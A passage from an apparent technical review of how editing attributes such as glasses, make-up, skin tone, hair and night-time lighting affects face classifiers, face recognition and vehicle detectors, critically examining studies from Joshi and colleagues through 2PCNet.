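Joshi and colleagues did not test whether the classifier had learned glasses as a shortcut for "male". Their method diagram shows a woman whose label changes to "male" when glasses are added to her face, as the shortcut would predict, but their results do not separate women labelled "male" from men labelled "female". If nearly all 240 errors were women, that would be good evidence for the shortcut, though glasses could produce the same pattern by hiding eye make-up.

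A second classifier, which judged age, was less sensitive to glasses. The search reduced its accuracy to 70%, compared with 87% on the worst of ten random settings. This 17-point gap was about half as large as the gap for the gender classifier.

Joshi and colleagues also compared their edits with attacks on individual pixels. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and they allowed these attacks to change any pixel by up to 1.74, the largest change that their best edits had made. That limit is 87% of the way from black to white, so the attacks were not restricted to imperceptible changes and could have painted over most of the face. The fast gradient sign method left accuracy at 91.6%, while a stronger method by Carlini and Wagner reduced it to zero.

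### The effect of more attributes

Editing three attributes with one Fader Network reduced accuracy more than editing one. Joshi and colleagues support this pattern with a theorem about a much simpler problem. Images of two classes form two clouds of points with opposite centres, and a linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. An adversary can move an image along k fixed directions, which stand for the editable attributes, but cannot change any pixel by more than ε. The theorem limits β, the share of images for which some permitted edit causes an error:

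β ≤ exp(−(m − k·c·ε)² / 2σ²)

Here m is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, and σ measures how widely the points spread. c combines how the directions are distributed across the pixels with how they affect the classifier's score. The result holds only while m is at least k·c·ε.

With invented values of m = 3, c·ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, and with c fixed, at most 4% of images can be misclassified when one attribute is editable, 32% when three are, and 88% when five are. The limit rises because each additional attribute lets the adversary push images closer to the boundary.

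The theorem gives a ceiling on errors, and a classifier can stay well below it even when the ceiling rises. Faces also don't form two neat clouds, and Joshi and colleagues describe the analysis as stylised and not directly applicable to deep networks. There is also some doubt about the exact formula, because their supplement states the theorem with √k, which would make the ceiling rise more slowly, but the proof below it ends with k.

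In experiments on artificial images made from handwritten digits, accuracy fell as the number of directions rose, which is consistent with the theorem. The evidence from AttGAN is less clear. Adding eyebrows to the five other attributes lowered accuracy after the optimiser's search from 70.4% to 39.4%, but accuracy on the worst of ten random settings rose from 32.8% to 40.4%. The sixth attribute may therefore have helped the optimiser search more effectively without exposing a new weakness in the classifier.

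### Edits inside the generative model

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) also edited attributes such as eyeglasses and hair colour in CelebA photographs, but attacked face verification. The edited photograph of one person had to pass as a photograph of another person chosen in advance, which is much harder than making a classifier switch between two gender labels.

They compared two ways of searching. Both begin with a photograph and an edited version, for instance one with glasses added.

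The simpler search uses a slider between the original attribute value and the new one. It cannot go beyond the new value, so it has no equivalent of the setting of 3 that Joshi and colleagues allowed. It succeeded for one of 1,280 people (0.08%) against the main verification network, and for between two and four against three other networks.

The other search changes the editor's feature map, a large grid of numbers that the editor uses to describe the face partway through producing a picture. The optimiser mixes the maps for the original and edited faces, and can use a different mixture at every position. This search succeeded almost 100% of the time against the same network.

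Adding or removing an attribute was therefore far from enough to make one person pass as another. The second search succeeded because it could make other changes to the picture while adding the attribute. An image it produced may look like the same face with new glasses, but the network's error on that image does not show that glasses cause the failure.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether pictures that had fooled one network would fool others. Between 2% and 24% of them fooled a second network when the false accept rate was held at one in 1,000. More of the errors should have carried over if glasses or hair colour were the main cause, so this result also suggests that they were not. Pictures optimised to meet a stricter standard transferred better, and 67.7% of them fooled Face++, a commercial service whose internal numbers the researchers could not see.

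To check whether the pictures looked natural, Qiu and colleagues collected 2,620 judgements from 77 people. Viewers chose the edited pictures as reasonable-looking in 39% of trials, compared with 30% for pictures from a pixel attack. They call the 39% close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but the margin of error was only about two percentage points, so the difference was real. Song and colleagues had earlier tested something else, asking workers to decide whether a picture still matched its label.

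Qiu and colleagues criticise the earlier face edits by Joshi and colleagues as blurry, and suggest that moving only a few sliders gives the optimiser too little freedom. More freedom made their attack stronger, but it also makes the results less useful for understanding everyday failures, because people can change their glasses but not the numbers inside an editor. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) searches over features that a model learned without attribute labels, such as the thickness of a handwritten stroke.

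Other researchers have fooled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, but those frames carry a deliberately computed pattern that ordinary eyewear lacks.

### Night edited into street scenes

Joshi and colleagues also applied their method to driving images. They trained AttGAN on time-of-day labels from the Berkeley driving dataset, then searched for changes to an image's time of day that would make a classifier misclassify it. Most of the published examples show cars that the classifier labelled as trucks or traffic signs after the edit. In others, it mistook traffic signs or trucks for cars.

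No failure rate was reported for the driving pictures. The main paper gives figures only for faces, and the supplement published with it at ICCV contains seven rows of driving pictures with a caption. The supplement does not give the number of images tried or the classifier's accuracy before the edits or at random times of day. The search might have succeeded on half of the images or on one in a thousand. The random comparison considerably changed the meaning of the glasses result, but nobody can make the same comparison for the driving pictures.

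The edited scenes may also differ from real nights. AttGAN learns how pictures with different time-of-day labels differ and imitates those differences. It does not calculate where headlamps shine or how a wet road reflects their light, so an edited image can look dark to a person but lack the glare that interferes with a real camera.

In addition, the software under test was a classifier, so it could mislabel a car but not overlook one. If it labels a car as a truck, a braking system could still treat the object as an obstacle. Labeling it as a traffic sign could be worse, since signs normally stand beside the road. The pictures don't show whether a detector would miss the car after dark, which is the more dangerous error.

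Qiu and colleagues produced a failure of that sort without changing the light. They inserted a car near a pedestrian in a street scene, and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, no longer marked the pedestrian, who was still visible. After a similar edit to another picture, the model labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. These too are individual examples with no failure rate. The feature map in this experiment contained 262,144 numbers, and the optimiser searched for a mixture of them that would fool the model, so an ordinary car in the same place might have had no effect.

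## Tests of face classifiers with real glasses, make-up and lighting, 2018 to 2026

The experiment by Joshi and colleagues could not show how often ordinary glasses cause errors, or rule out that the editing software caused some of the errors. Researchers have used methods that can settle both points to study make-up, skin tone and hair. Nobody appears to have published such a test for ordinary eyeglasses and gender labels, so the evidence about glasses has to come from related experiments.

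### Ways to isolate one item on a face

In the most direct design, researchers photograph the same people with and without an item such as glasses, keeping the lighting, camera and pose the same. Suppose they photograph 200 women, and a gender classifier labels four of them "male" without glasses and 16 with glasses. It mislabels two women in both photographs, so the label changes from right to wrong for 14 women and from wrong to right for two. If glasses made no difference, these 16 changes should split about evenly, and 14 or more would be from right to wrong in only about one in 500 experiments. A few hundred volunteers would therefore be enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 8%.

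Researchers who can't get such pairs can match groups instead, for example by comparing women with and without glasses who have similar ages and hairstyles. They can only match characteristics that somebody has recorded. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017) re-examined a collection of eye photographs used to train software to recognise gender from the iris. Just over 60% of the women's images showed visible make-up, compared with none of the men's. A simple threshold rule separated the men from the women without make-up with only about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Software trained on these images may have partly learned to detect mascara.

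A third option is to edit the item into a picture without an optimiser, then ask raters whether the result looks real and what else has changed. But raters can only catch side effects they are asked about.

### Make-up on the same faces

In *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, Chen, Dantcheva and Ross (2014) tested three gender classifiers on photographs of the same people before and after make-up. The photographs came from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves look like women and 32 women made themselves look like men. The researchers used two pictures from before and two from after for each person, cropped to the face to limit the influence of hair and clothing. The people in the videos didn't use an optimiser and weren't trying to fool software.

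| Classifier | Men's pictures labelled "male", before make-up | After | Women's pictures labelled "female", before make-up | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 68% | 7% | 100% | 39% |
| AdaBoost | 78% | 30% | 53% | 9% |
| OpenBR | 55% | 15% | 72% | 47% |

The commercial product mislabelled almost a third of the men's pictures even before make-up, although it labelled about 97% of men correctly on a standard set of photographs. Someone who saw only the pictures taken after make-up would have blamed make-up for all of the errors. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted changes only among pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly before make-up. The commercial product changed its answer on 39 of the 41 men's pictures it had initially labelled correctly.

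These results show that visibly altering a face can change most of a classifier's answers without any search. But the make-up was meant to alter apparent gender, so it was not a benign change. The men covered traces of facial hair with foundation, and the women drew on beards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may have similar difficulty with such faces. Glasses rarely cause people that difficulty, so these error rates can't be applied to glasses.

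### Skin tone and hair in official portraits

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, asked why the commercial classifiers in *Gender Shades* made so many errors on darker-skinned women. They collected 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from the same six countries and ran IBM's Watson gender classifier on them. Watson correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women, 98.5% of lighter-skinned women and over 99% of men in both groups.

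They then changed the skin tone in each portrait and left the rest of the face alone. Their simpler method separates the brightness of each pixel from its colour, finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels, and works out the difference δ between that and the brightness they want. It then shifts the brightness values Y:

new Y = old Y + δ

A slower method reshapes the whole spread of brightness in the skin to match a target, which produces more realistic pictures.

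Altering skin tone changed few of the classifier's answers. Lightening the skin of 212 darker-skinned women corrected five errors with the simpler method and nine with the slower one. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors with the simpler method and two with the slower one. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect.

That is broadly right, but "minimal" may be slightly too strong. Nine women make up about a quarter of the classifier's errors on this group. The more realistic method also slightly lowered the average "male" score of darker-skinned women (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.071, which just excludes zero). Even so, those nine women account for only about four percentage points of a 16-point gap.

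The portraits had uniform lighting, so the study can't show how well the classifier works when a lamp lights one side of the face. As described, the simpler method adds the same amount to every pixel, which brightens the whole photograph evenly. The classifier was stable under this edit, which fits the older finding by Adini and colleagues that software is affected much less when a lamp gets brighter than when it moves.

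Hair length made a larger difference. The classifier was right for 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%).

These numbers allow a rough matched comparison. With their actual mix of hair lengths, the accuracy for darker-skinned women works out at about 80%. If only 46% of them had short hair, it would be

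0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% ≈ 84%.

The difference in hairstyles explains about four points of the gap, but most of the gap remains. This estimate is approximate, because the overall accuracies calculated from the hair figures are a few points lower than those Muthukumar and colleagues report.

They also trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One of these was still less accurate for darker-skinned women (66.3%) than for lighter-skinned women (80.6%), which shows that a classifier can have this gap without hair in the image. They infer that hair is unimportant, but this doesn't follow, because Watson was given images that included hair and may have used it.

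In their last experiment, Muthukumar and colleagues searched each portrait for the smallest set of features that was enough for a classifier to give the same label as it gave the full portrait. For women, these were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that the network learned to associate make-up with women from the celebrity photographs in CelebA, its training set. This fits the idea that glasses cause errors by hiding eye make-up, but that remains a hypothesis because the researchers didn't put glasses on the faces. They also used a small network of their own, since they couldn't inspect Watson.

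### One attribute at a time, checked by human raters

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues generated matched faces to get around the shortage of matched photographs.

1. A generative model called StyleGAN2 produced 5,000 faces from lists of numbers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each face for attributes such as gender, hair length, skin colour, age and make-up.
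2. For each attribute, a linear model found the direction in which to move the numbers so that the attribute would change.
3. Some directions overlapped, so that shortening a person's hair also made the face look more masculine. The researchers adjusted each direction until it was at right angles to the original directions for all the other attributes.
4. From each of 1,000 starting points, the software generated eight versions of a face, covering two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders.
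5. Five workers rated each attribute of every version, and their ratings served as the correct answers.

The last step protects against edits that don't work as intended. In one example, the software was supposed to draw a woman but the raters saw a man, so the researchers counted the face as male. They also excluded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, along with children and teenagers, which left 5,335 pictures for the main comparison.

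Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two gender classifiers of the same design, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection meant to be less skewed. On real parliamentary portraits, both did much worse on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. On matched faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair.

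To separate the attributes further, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each classifier's errors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of an error, each x records whether a face has a certain attribute, and each β is how much that attribute raises or lowers the log odds of an error when the other attributes stay the same. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, but skin colour had a negligible effect.

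This agrees with Muthukumar and colleagues about skin tone. The results about hair seem to conflict but can both be true, because one experiment measured whether visible hair affects a classifier and the other measured whether a gap remains when the hair is hidden.

Human raters didn't record every unintended change the software made. When it lengthened men's hair, it often added a beard. A beard makes a man easier to label, which may be why long hair didn't increase errors on men. The software also tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman. Nobody had asked the raters about earrings, so the regression couldn't correct for them. If the classifiers used earrings as a cue for "female", the edits may have made darker-skinned women too easy to label and hidden a real effect of skin tone.

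The raters didn't record glasses either. Balakrishnan and colleagues' method would work well for glasses if someone added them to the list of attributes.

### How Semantic Image Attack ranks attributes

*Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes eyeglasses among its 15 attributes. The method again uses an optimiser, but to find out which attributes a model is most sensitive to. It combines the attribute edits of Joshi and colleagues with small pixel changes, and uses the same type of editor, AttGAN.

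At each of 200 steps, the method works out whether raising or lowering each attribute would increase the classifier's loss, and moves every attribute by the same small amount in the harmful direction. It does the same to every pixel, up to a tight limit. Attribute values have to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out the extreme settings that Joshi and colleagues allowed. The sensitivity to an attribute is then the average distance that it moved across N photographs:

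s = (1/N) Σ |final value − starting value|

On the first 10,000 photographs in CelebA, a gender classifier was most sensitive to lipstick and beards. A classifier that detected eyeglasses was most sensitive to lipstick and age, which is strange for that task. An ordinary accuracy figure would not show this kind of dependence.

The ranking is less informative about glasses than it looks. Since every attribute moves by the same amount at each step, the score reflects how consistently an attribute moves in one direction much more than how strongly it affects the answer. The score also depends on the attribute's starting value. Suppose a classifier treats glasses as evidence for "male". The search can add glasses to a woman's face, but to make a man look female it would have to remove his glasses, and most men in CelebA have none. It can both add lipstick to men and remove it from women. Glasses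 could therefore rank below lipstick even if they were just as damaging on women's faces. Luo and colleagues also ran the search on one attribute at a time and got a consistent ranking, but that version has the same restriction.

The pixel changes make it harder to tell what caused the errors. Changing only pixels fooled the eyeglasses classifier on 1.8% of photographs, changing only attributes fooled it on 32.7%, and changing both fooled it on 68.2%. The combined attack fooled the gender classifier on 88.2%. As with earlier searches, these rates are for images chosen to cause errors. Redrawing the photographs without any change fooled the eyeglasses classifier only 0.02% of the time, so the editor itself did not cause that classifier's result.

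### Glasses, sunglasses and masks in face recognition

Researchers have tested the effect of glasses more directly in face recognition. There, glasses can make two pictures of the same person look less alike, whether or not men wear glasses more often than women.

Errors in face recognition do not reliably predict errors in gender classification. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu and Albiero, 2021) compared three gender classifiers with two recognition systems on photographs of Black and white men and women. The recognition systems were less likely to confuse a photograph with one of somebody else when its gender had been misclassified. But they were more likely to miss a match between two photographs of the same person when some of that person's photographs had been classified correctly and others incorrectly.

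*Longitudinal Analysis of Mask and No-Mask on Child Face Recognition* (2021) includes a test on 222 boys and 222 girls who wore eyeglasses in their photographs. At a false accept rate of 0.01%, a commercial system recognised 99.6% of the boys and 100% of the girls. With masks in both photographs, these rates fell to 81.3% and 94.4%. The rate for boys with FaceNet, a widely used recognition network, fell from 68.7% to 27.3%. The commercial result shows that glasses need not be a serious obstacle when a person wears them in both photographs, but it doesn't cover the harder case, in which someone puts them on or takes them off between photographs.

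Sunglasses cause problems for face matching when they appear in only one of the two photographs. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) describes an experiment that added sunglasses to good-quality photographs and compared them with a gallery of faces without sunglasses. The resulting shift in similarity scores was measured as d-prime, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. The shift was 2.67 for women and 2.83 for men when both photographs showed the same person, but only 0.30 and 0.44 when they showed different people.

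If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and a system's threshold accepts 99.9% of same-person pairs without sunglasses, a drop of 2.67 would cut that to about 66% for women, and a drop of 2.83 would cut it to about 60% for men. The real system may behave differently, especially if it returns a ranked list of candidates instead of applying a threshold. In the experiment, scores for same-person and different-person pairs were still separable, partly because the original photographs were so good. Clear glasses probably have a much smaller effect because, unlike dark lenses, they don't hide the eyes.

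Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, compared glasses with other edits. They generated 100,000 faces with StyleGAN and searched for small changes to 5,000 of them that would make a recognition network match the edited face to somebody else. The search could change pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, within a shared budget:

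Σ (δᵢ / εᵢ)² ≤ 1

δᵢ is the change in attribute i, and εᵢ is the largest change that the researchers thought would still leave the same recognisable person. After the search, the ArcFace network still identified 84.9% of the faces, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9% and 71.0%.

Pérez and colleagues then ranked the attributes by how much of the budget the search had used on each. Eyeglasses came first for all three networks, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers suggest that the networks rely disproportionately on whether a person wears glasses, and note that people also struggle to recognise somebody who has put glasses on or taken them off.

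The results agree across three networks, which makes this the best evidence here that glasses matter more than some other ordinary changes. But the researchers chose each limit εᵢ by looking at generated faces, and a generous limit for glasses would make the search change them more. They also admit that changing one attribute in StyleGAN can partly change others, so an edit to the glasses may have altered something else about the face.

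Human raters could help with both problems. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) describes 48,000 pairs of generated faces with 555,000 human judgements, including whether two pictures show the same person. Asking raters the same question about the edits by Pérez and colleagues would show which ones preserved identity.

Make-up also affects recognition. Albiero, K.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that photographs of women without make-up gave better scores for pairs showing the same woman but worse scores for pairs showing different women. Accuracy also remained lower for women than for men when the researchers trained a network on equal numbers of each. According to *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), hairstyle is one of the main causes of women's lower accuracy in both recognition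 and gender classification.

### Tests of current models

Most of the systems in these experiments are now old. In the closest recent study, *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) found that edited cosmetic changes could substantially alter the age estimates of eight systems, including three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. There seems to be no comparable test of how current vision-language models or face-analysis services assign gender labels when eyewear or lighting changes. Newer models have trained on far more varied photographs than those in CelebA, which might weaken a link between glasses and men but will not remove it if men wear glasses more often in those photographs too.

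## Vehicle detection at night, 2017 to 2026

Researchers can count a vehicle detector's errors on large collections of real photographs taken at night, whereas research on glasses lacks comparable collections. Darkness changes several things about a photograph at once.

### What darkness does to an image

A camera sensor counts photons, the particles that make up light. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel receives N of them on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

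N / √N = √N.

A pixel's reading varies by about 1% when it receives 10,000 photons by day and by 10% when it receives 100 photons at night. The camera can brighten the picture afterwards, but that amplifies this noise too.

Suppose a dark car sends 110 photons to each pixel and the road behind it sends 100 (invented numbers). The difference of 10 photons is about the same as the noise, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling the car from the road. Averaging over n pixels reduces the noise to about 10/√n. A nearby car that covers 100 pixels therefore stands out from the road by ten times the noise, while a distant one that covers four pixels stands out by only twice the noise.

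A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A car crossing the view at 50 km/h travels 1.4 cm during a 1/1000-second exposure and 46 cm during a 1/30-second exposure. In *2PCNet*, Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023) add that a camera may fail to focus in the dark because there is nothing for it to focus on.

Headlamps cause the opposite problem by sending the camera more light than its pixels can record. Some of that light scatters inside the lens and spreads over neighbouring pixels. Glare or darkness hides the body of the car, leaving the lamps visible. *Enhancing Nighttime Vehicle Detection with Day-to-Night Style Transfer and Labeling-Free Augmentation* (Yang, Zhen and colleagues, 2024) describes headlamps and tail lights as almost the only obvious features of a vehicle at night.

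Early night detectors identified vehicles by finding bright spots and pairing those that had similar shapes and a plausible distance between them. But two street lights can have nearly the same arrangement as a pair of tail lights, as Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimized Loss Functions for Object detection*.

Each of these changes makes particular errors more likely.

| Change in the image | Likely errors |
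|---|---|
| Noise and low contrast | Missed vehicles, especially dark or distant ones |
| Blur | Missed vehicles, or boxes in the wrong place |
| Glare | Missed vehicles near a bright lamp, and false vehicles at reflections |
| Lost body outline | Trucks labelled as cars and the reverse, since both look like a pair of lights |
| Lamps as the main cue | False vehicles at street lights, and missed vehicles with their lamps off |

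At night, a driver can see an oncoming car's headlamps reflected on a guardrail before the car comes round the bend. Most detectors ignore this light and need the car itself to be visible. *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (Saralajew, Ohnemus et al., 2021) cites an experiment in which drivers noticed oncoming cars 1.7 seconds earlier, on average, than a camera-based assistance system. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time.

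### Automated searches for steering errors

In 2017, two research tools automatically searched for driving errors under altered light and weather. Both tested networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle without detecting vehicles first.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared three steering networks based on an Nvidia design. Its optimiser changed a road image until one network steered differently from the others. To avoid finding the same fault repeatedly, it also favoured images that activated parts of the networks that earlier images had not. In the lighting test, it could only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount. In one example, slightly darkening the image made a network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

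From 2,000 starting images, the search found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network. All three networks had scored above 99.9% on ordinary test images, but that score was one minus the mean squared steering error, not the share of correct decisions. The disagreement counts are not error rates either, because the optimiser chose the brightness and a disagreement alone does not show which network is wrong.

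Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, used human steering as the standard instead. They altered images in ways such as changing the brightness or contrast and adding blur, artificial rain or fog, assuming that the right steering angle stays about the same. With the threshold set at five times a network's usual squared steering error, their software flagged 6,339 errors across three networks from a public competition. The researchers reviewed these and judged 130 to be false alarms.

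Darkness contributed little to that total. Fog accounted for 4,448 of the errors, and 4,112 of those came from one network. Changes in brightness accounted for 144 and changes in contrast for 43, together 3% of the total.

The count also depends heavily on λ. For the simpler changes, including brightness and contrast, the software flagged 23,391 images when λ was 1, but only 330 when it was 5 and three when it was 10. These counts are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a change in light is.

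The flagged images were more useful for training. Tian and colleagues retrained one network with artificial fog and rain, which cut its squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Its error on the unaltered images was 0.09 after retraining, so the artificial weather made little difference by this measure. However, the network was tested on the same kind of artificial weather it had trained on, and real fog may differ.

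Both tools darkened images by subtracting the same amount from every pixel. This didn't simulate night, because it added no noise or lit headlamps.

### Street lights reported as cars

A fixed camera can show the same street by day and by night, so the two sets of images don't differ in location. Tung, Kelleher and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras*, collected more than five million images from 140 public cameras over 24 hours and ran YOLO on them. They hand-labelled a small sample of images in which people and cars were clearly visible. They counted a detection if its confidence score was at least 0.3 and its box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the hand-drawn box.

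| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that YOLO found | 80% | 12% |
| People that YOLO found | 60% | 6% |
| Cars reported where there were none | 1% | 29% |

When one camera showed a scene without cars, YOLO correctly reported none by day, but at night it misidentified street lights as headlamps and reported cars. Jiang and colleagues describe this error. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more cars would make it more common.

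Another camera showed a black pickup truck that stayed parked while night fell. At 8 pm, YOLO detected it with a confidence score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.67. At 9 pm the score was 0.64 and the IoU 0.36, and at 10 pm, with only street lighting left, YOLO no longer detected the truck. Since the truck did not move, the change in light is by far the most likely cause of the decline.

At 9 pm YOLO still detected the truck with a fairly high score, but the box was too inaccurate to count, so the truck would have been a miss in the table. The 12% figure may therefore treat some cars as missed that YOLO detected but located badly. That is a less serious error than failing to detect them, though a braking system also needs the location.

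Tung and colleagues do not say how many cars and people the percentages are based on, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 12% unless the sample was tiny. The exact figures don't transfer to driving, because many of these cameras are farther from the scene than a dashboard camera would be. YOLO was also unreliable on images taken only a second apart, sometimes detecting one car when two had stayed in view.

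Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce the false cars by changing the loss used in training. For a box that should have been background, they multiply the usual penalty for a wrong label by

(1 − IoU)^γ,

where IoU is the overlap between the predicted box and a real vehicle. With γ at 2, a box around two street lights overlaps no vehicle and gets the full penalty. A box that overlaps a real car by 0.8 gets only 4% of it, since it is nearly right. Training then concentrates on false vehicles that have no real vehicle nearby. Jiang and colleagues report far fewer false detections from street lights and similar lamps.

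### Day and night in the Berkeley driving dataset

For footage from a moving car, researchers often use BDD100K, the Berkeley driving dataset that Joshi and colleagues used for their time-of-day edits. Yu, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *BDD100K* (2018) as 100,000 driving videos with labels for ten tasks. They chose varied places and weather so that models trained on it would be less likely to fail in new conditions. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), the videos last about 40 seconds and come from more than 50,000 trips in areas such as New York and San Francisco Bay. The dataset marks the time of day, so researchers can train a detector on day images alone and test it at night.

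Kennerley and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then labels each one, on night images. Its average precision was 41.1 when trained on labelled day images and 46.2 when trained on labelled night images.

The gap was largest for traffic lights (41.0 against 52.2), substantial for cars (66.6 against 73.6) and small for pedestrians (50.0 against 52.1). A traffic light at night may appear as little more than a coloured spot, which would explain why a detector trained only on daytime images, where the whole housing is visible, did badly.

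These figures show how much worse a detector does at night when its training set has no night images. They can't be used to compare its results by day and by night, because Kennerley and colleagues tested only at night. The overall averages also look too low, because they equal the sum of nine published scores divided by ten. A tenth kind of object, probably trains, seems to have counted as zero.

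Scores at night also depend on labels that people find hard to draw. Saralajew and colleagues asked several experts to draw boxes around the same headlamps and reflections. The experts' boxes around directly visible lights had a median IoU of 52%, barely above the 50% that many tests require of a detector. Annotators should agree more on vehicles, because a car has clearer edges than a patch of light. But if they can't see a dark car, they leave it unlabeled, and a detector that finds it is marked as making a false detection.

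### How many labelled night images a detector needs

The simplest remedy is to label night images and train on them. To measure how much this helps, Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained YOLOv5s, a small detector, on five sets of 40,000 images from BDD100K, each with more night images and fewer day images than the last. Xu tested the detectors only on night images, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

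| Night images among the 40,000 | mAP at night | mAP with translated images added | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 37.9% | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 41.9% | 44.3% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 43.4% | 45.5% | 2.1 |
| 15,000 | 44.1% | 45.4% | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 45.5% | 45.7% | 0.2 |

The first 5,000 night images raised mAP by 10.1 points and the next 15,000 raised it by another 3.6, so the average gain per image was about eight times larger for the first 5,000. Night images are clearly worth collecting for a team that has none, but a team that already has 20,000 should probably spend its money on something else.

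Xu used the same random seed for every training set and reports no repeated runs, so the drop from 2.1 to 1.3 points in the last column could be due to chance. The overall decline from 6.1 to 0.2 is much less likely to be. The detectors passed through their training images only 20 times. Longer training might have raised all the scores, perhaps most for the detectors trained on more night images.

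Xu planned to test the detectors on day images too, but reports only the night results. We can't tell whether replacing half the day images in the training set with night ones made the detector worse by day. This matters to a developer choosing the mix of training images for a car that drives both day and night.

### Translating day images into night

The last two columns of the table come from a method of producing labelled night images from labelled day images. Software makes a day image look like night, and since the cars stay in the same places, the boxes drawn on the day image still apply.

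Translation would be easy to learn from pairs of photographs showing the same traffic at noon and at midnight, but such pairs hardly exist. CycleGAN, which Xu used, does without them. It trains one generator G to turn day into night and another, F, to turn night into day, while two further networks try to distinguish the generated pictures from real ones. A generator could fool these networks with any convincing night scene, even one in which the cars had moved. CycleGAN discourages this by translating each image there and back and penalising the difference from the original:

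L = |F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a day image and y is a night image. If G removed a car from the scene, F would have trouble putting it back in the right place.

When the detector's training set had no real night images, translated ones raised mAP from 31.8% to 37.9%, about 60% of the improvement from 5,000 real night images. CycleGAN had trained on 4,386 real night images, so the method still needed night photographs, though not labels for them. Xu also shows a translated image with green noise in the sky, which would not appear on a real night.

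Headlamps are harder to imitate. Yang and colleagues tried using editing software that follows written instructions to turn day into night and switch on the headlamps, but the lamps looked unrealistic. They trained their translation network on night scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator in which vehicles have working lamps. For labels, they ran YOLO11, a recent detector, on the original day images and copied its boxes to the translated versions. This saves work but also copies any mistakes YOLO11 made on the day images.

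After further training on 124 hand-labelled real night images and 163 translated images, YOLO11's recall rose from 0.246 to 0.883 on 38 real night images from roadside cameras.

The rise is probably real but smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues sorted vehicles into two new categories, sedans in one and SUVs, vans, pickups and larger vehicles in the other. The original YOLO11 had never trained on these categories, so they counted everything it called a "car" as a sedan. An SUV that it correctly detected as a car was therefore scored as the wrong category, an error that had nothing to do with darkness. The further training taught the model both the new categories and how vehicles look at night, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues also didn't train a version on the 124 real night images alone, which would have shown what the translated images added.

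*Let There be Light* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) turns each night image into a day-like one and passes it to a detector trained on day images, so the detector doesn't need retraining. Generators like those in CycleGAN shrink an image and enlarge it again, which can destroy the outline of a car. Fu and colleagues avoid this by recalculating each pixel from the 5 by 5 block around it, using weights that a network chooses for each block.

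Fu and colleagues report better detection at night on traffic images from an urban expressway in Xi'an. Yang and colleagues object that these images were taken from above and so lack the darkness and headlamp glare of a rural road. Any method of this kind can brighten the outline of a car that the sensor recorded faintly, but if the sensor did not record the outline, any outline the software adds is a guess.

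### Domain adaptation with 2PCNet

Domain adaptation uses real night images without labels. Many methods do this with two copies of a detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels the night images, and the student learns from those labels as if a person had drawn them.

Because the teacher was trained on daytime images, it labels a car under a street lamp correctly but misses one in the dark, so the student trains mainly on easy cases. Worse, the teacher may confidently label a reflection as a car. The student learns this mistake, and because the teacher's weights follow the student's, the teacher's confidence in the wrong label increases.

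Kennerley and colleagues designed 2PCNet to interrupt this cycle. It works as follows.

1. The student trains on labelled day images. Software randomly darkens some of them, lowers the contrast or adds blur, noise and artificial glare. It leaves random patches unchanged, because real night scenes are unevenly lit.
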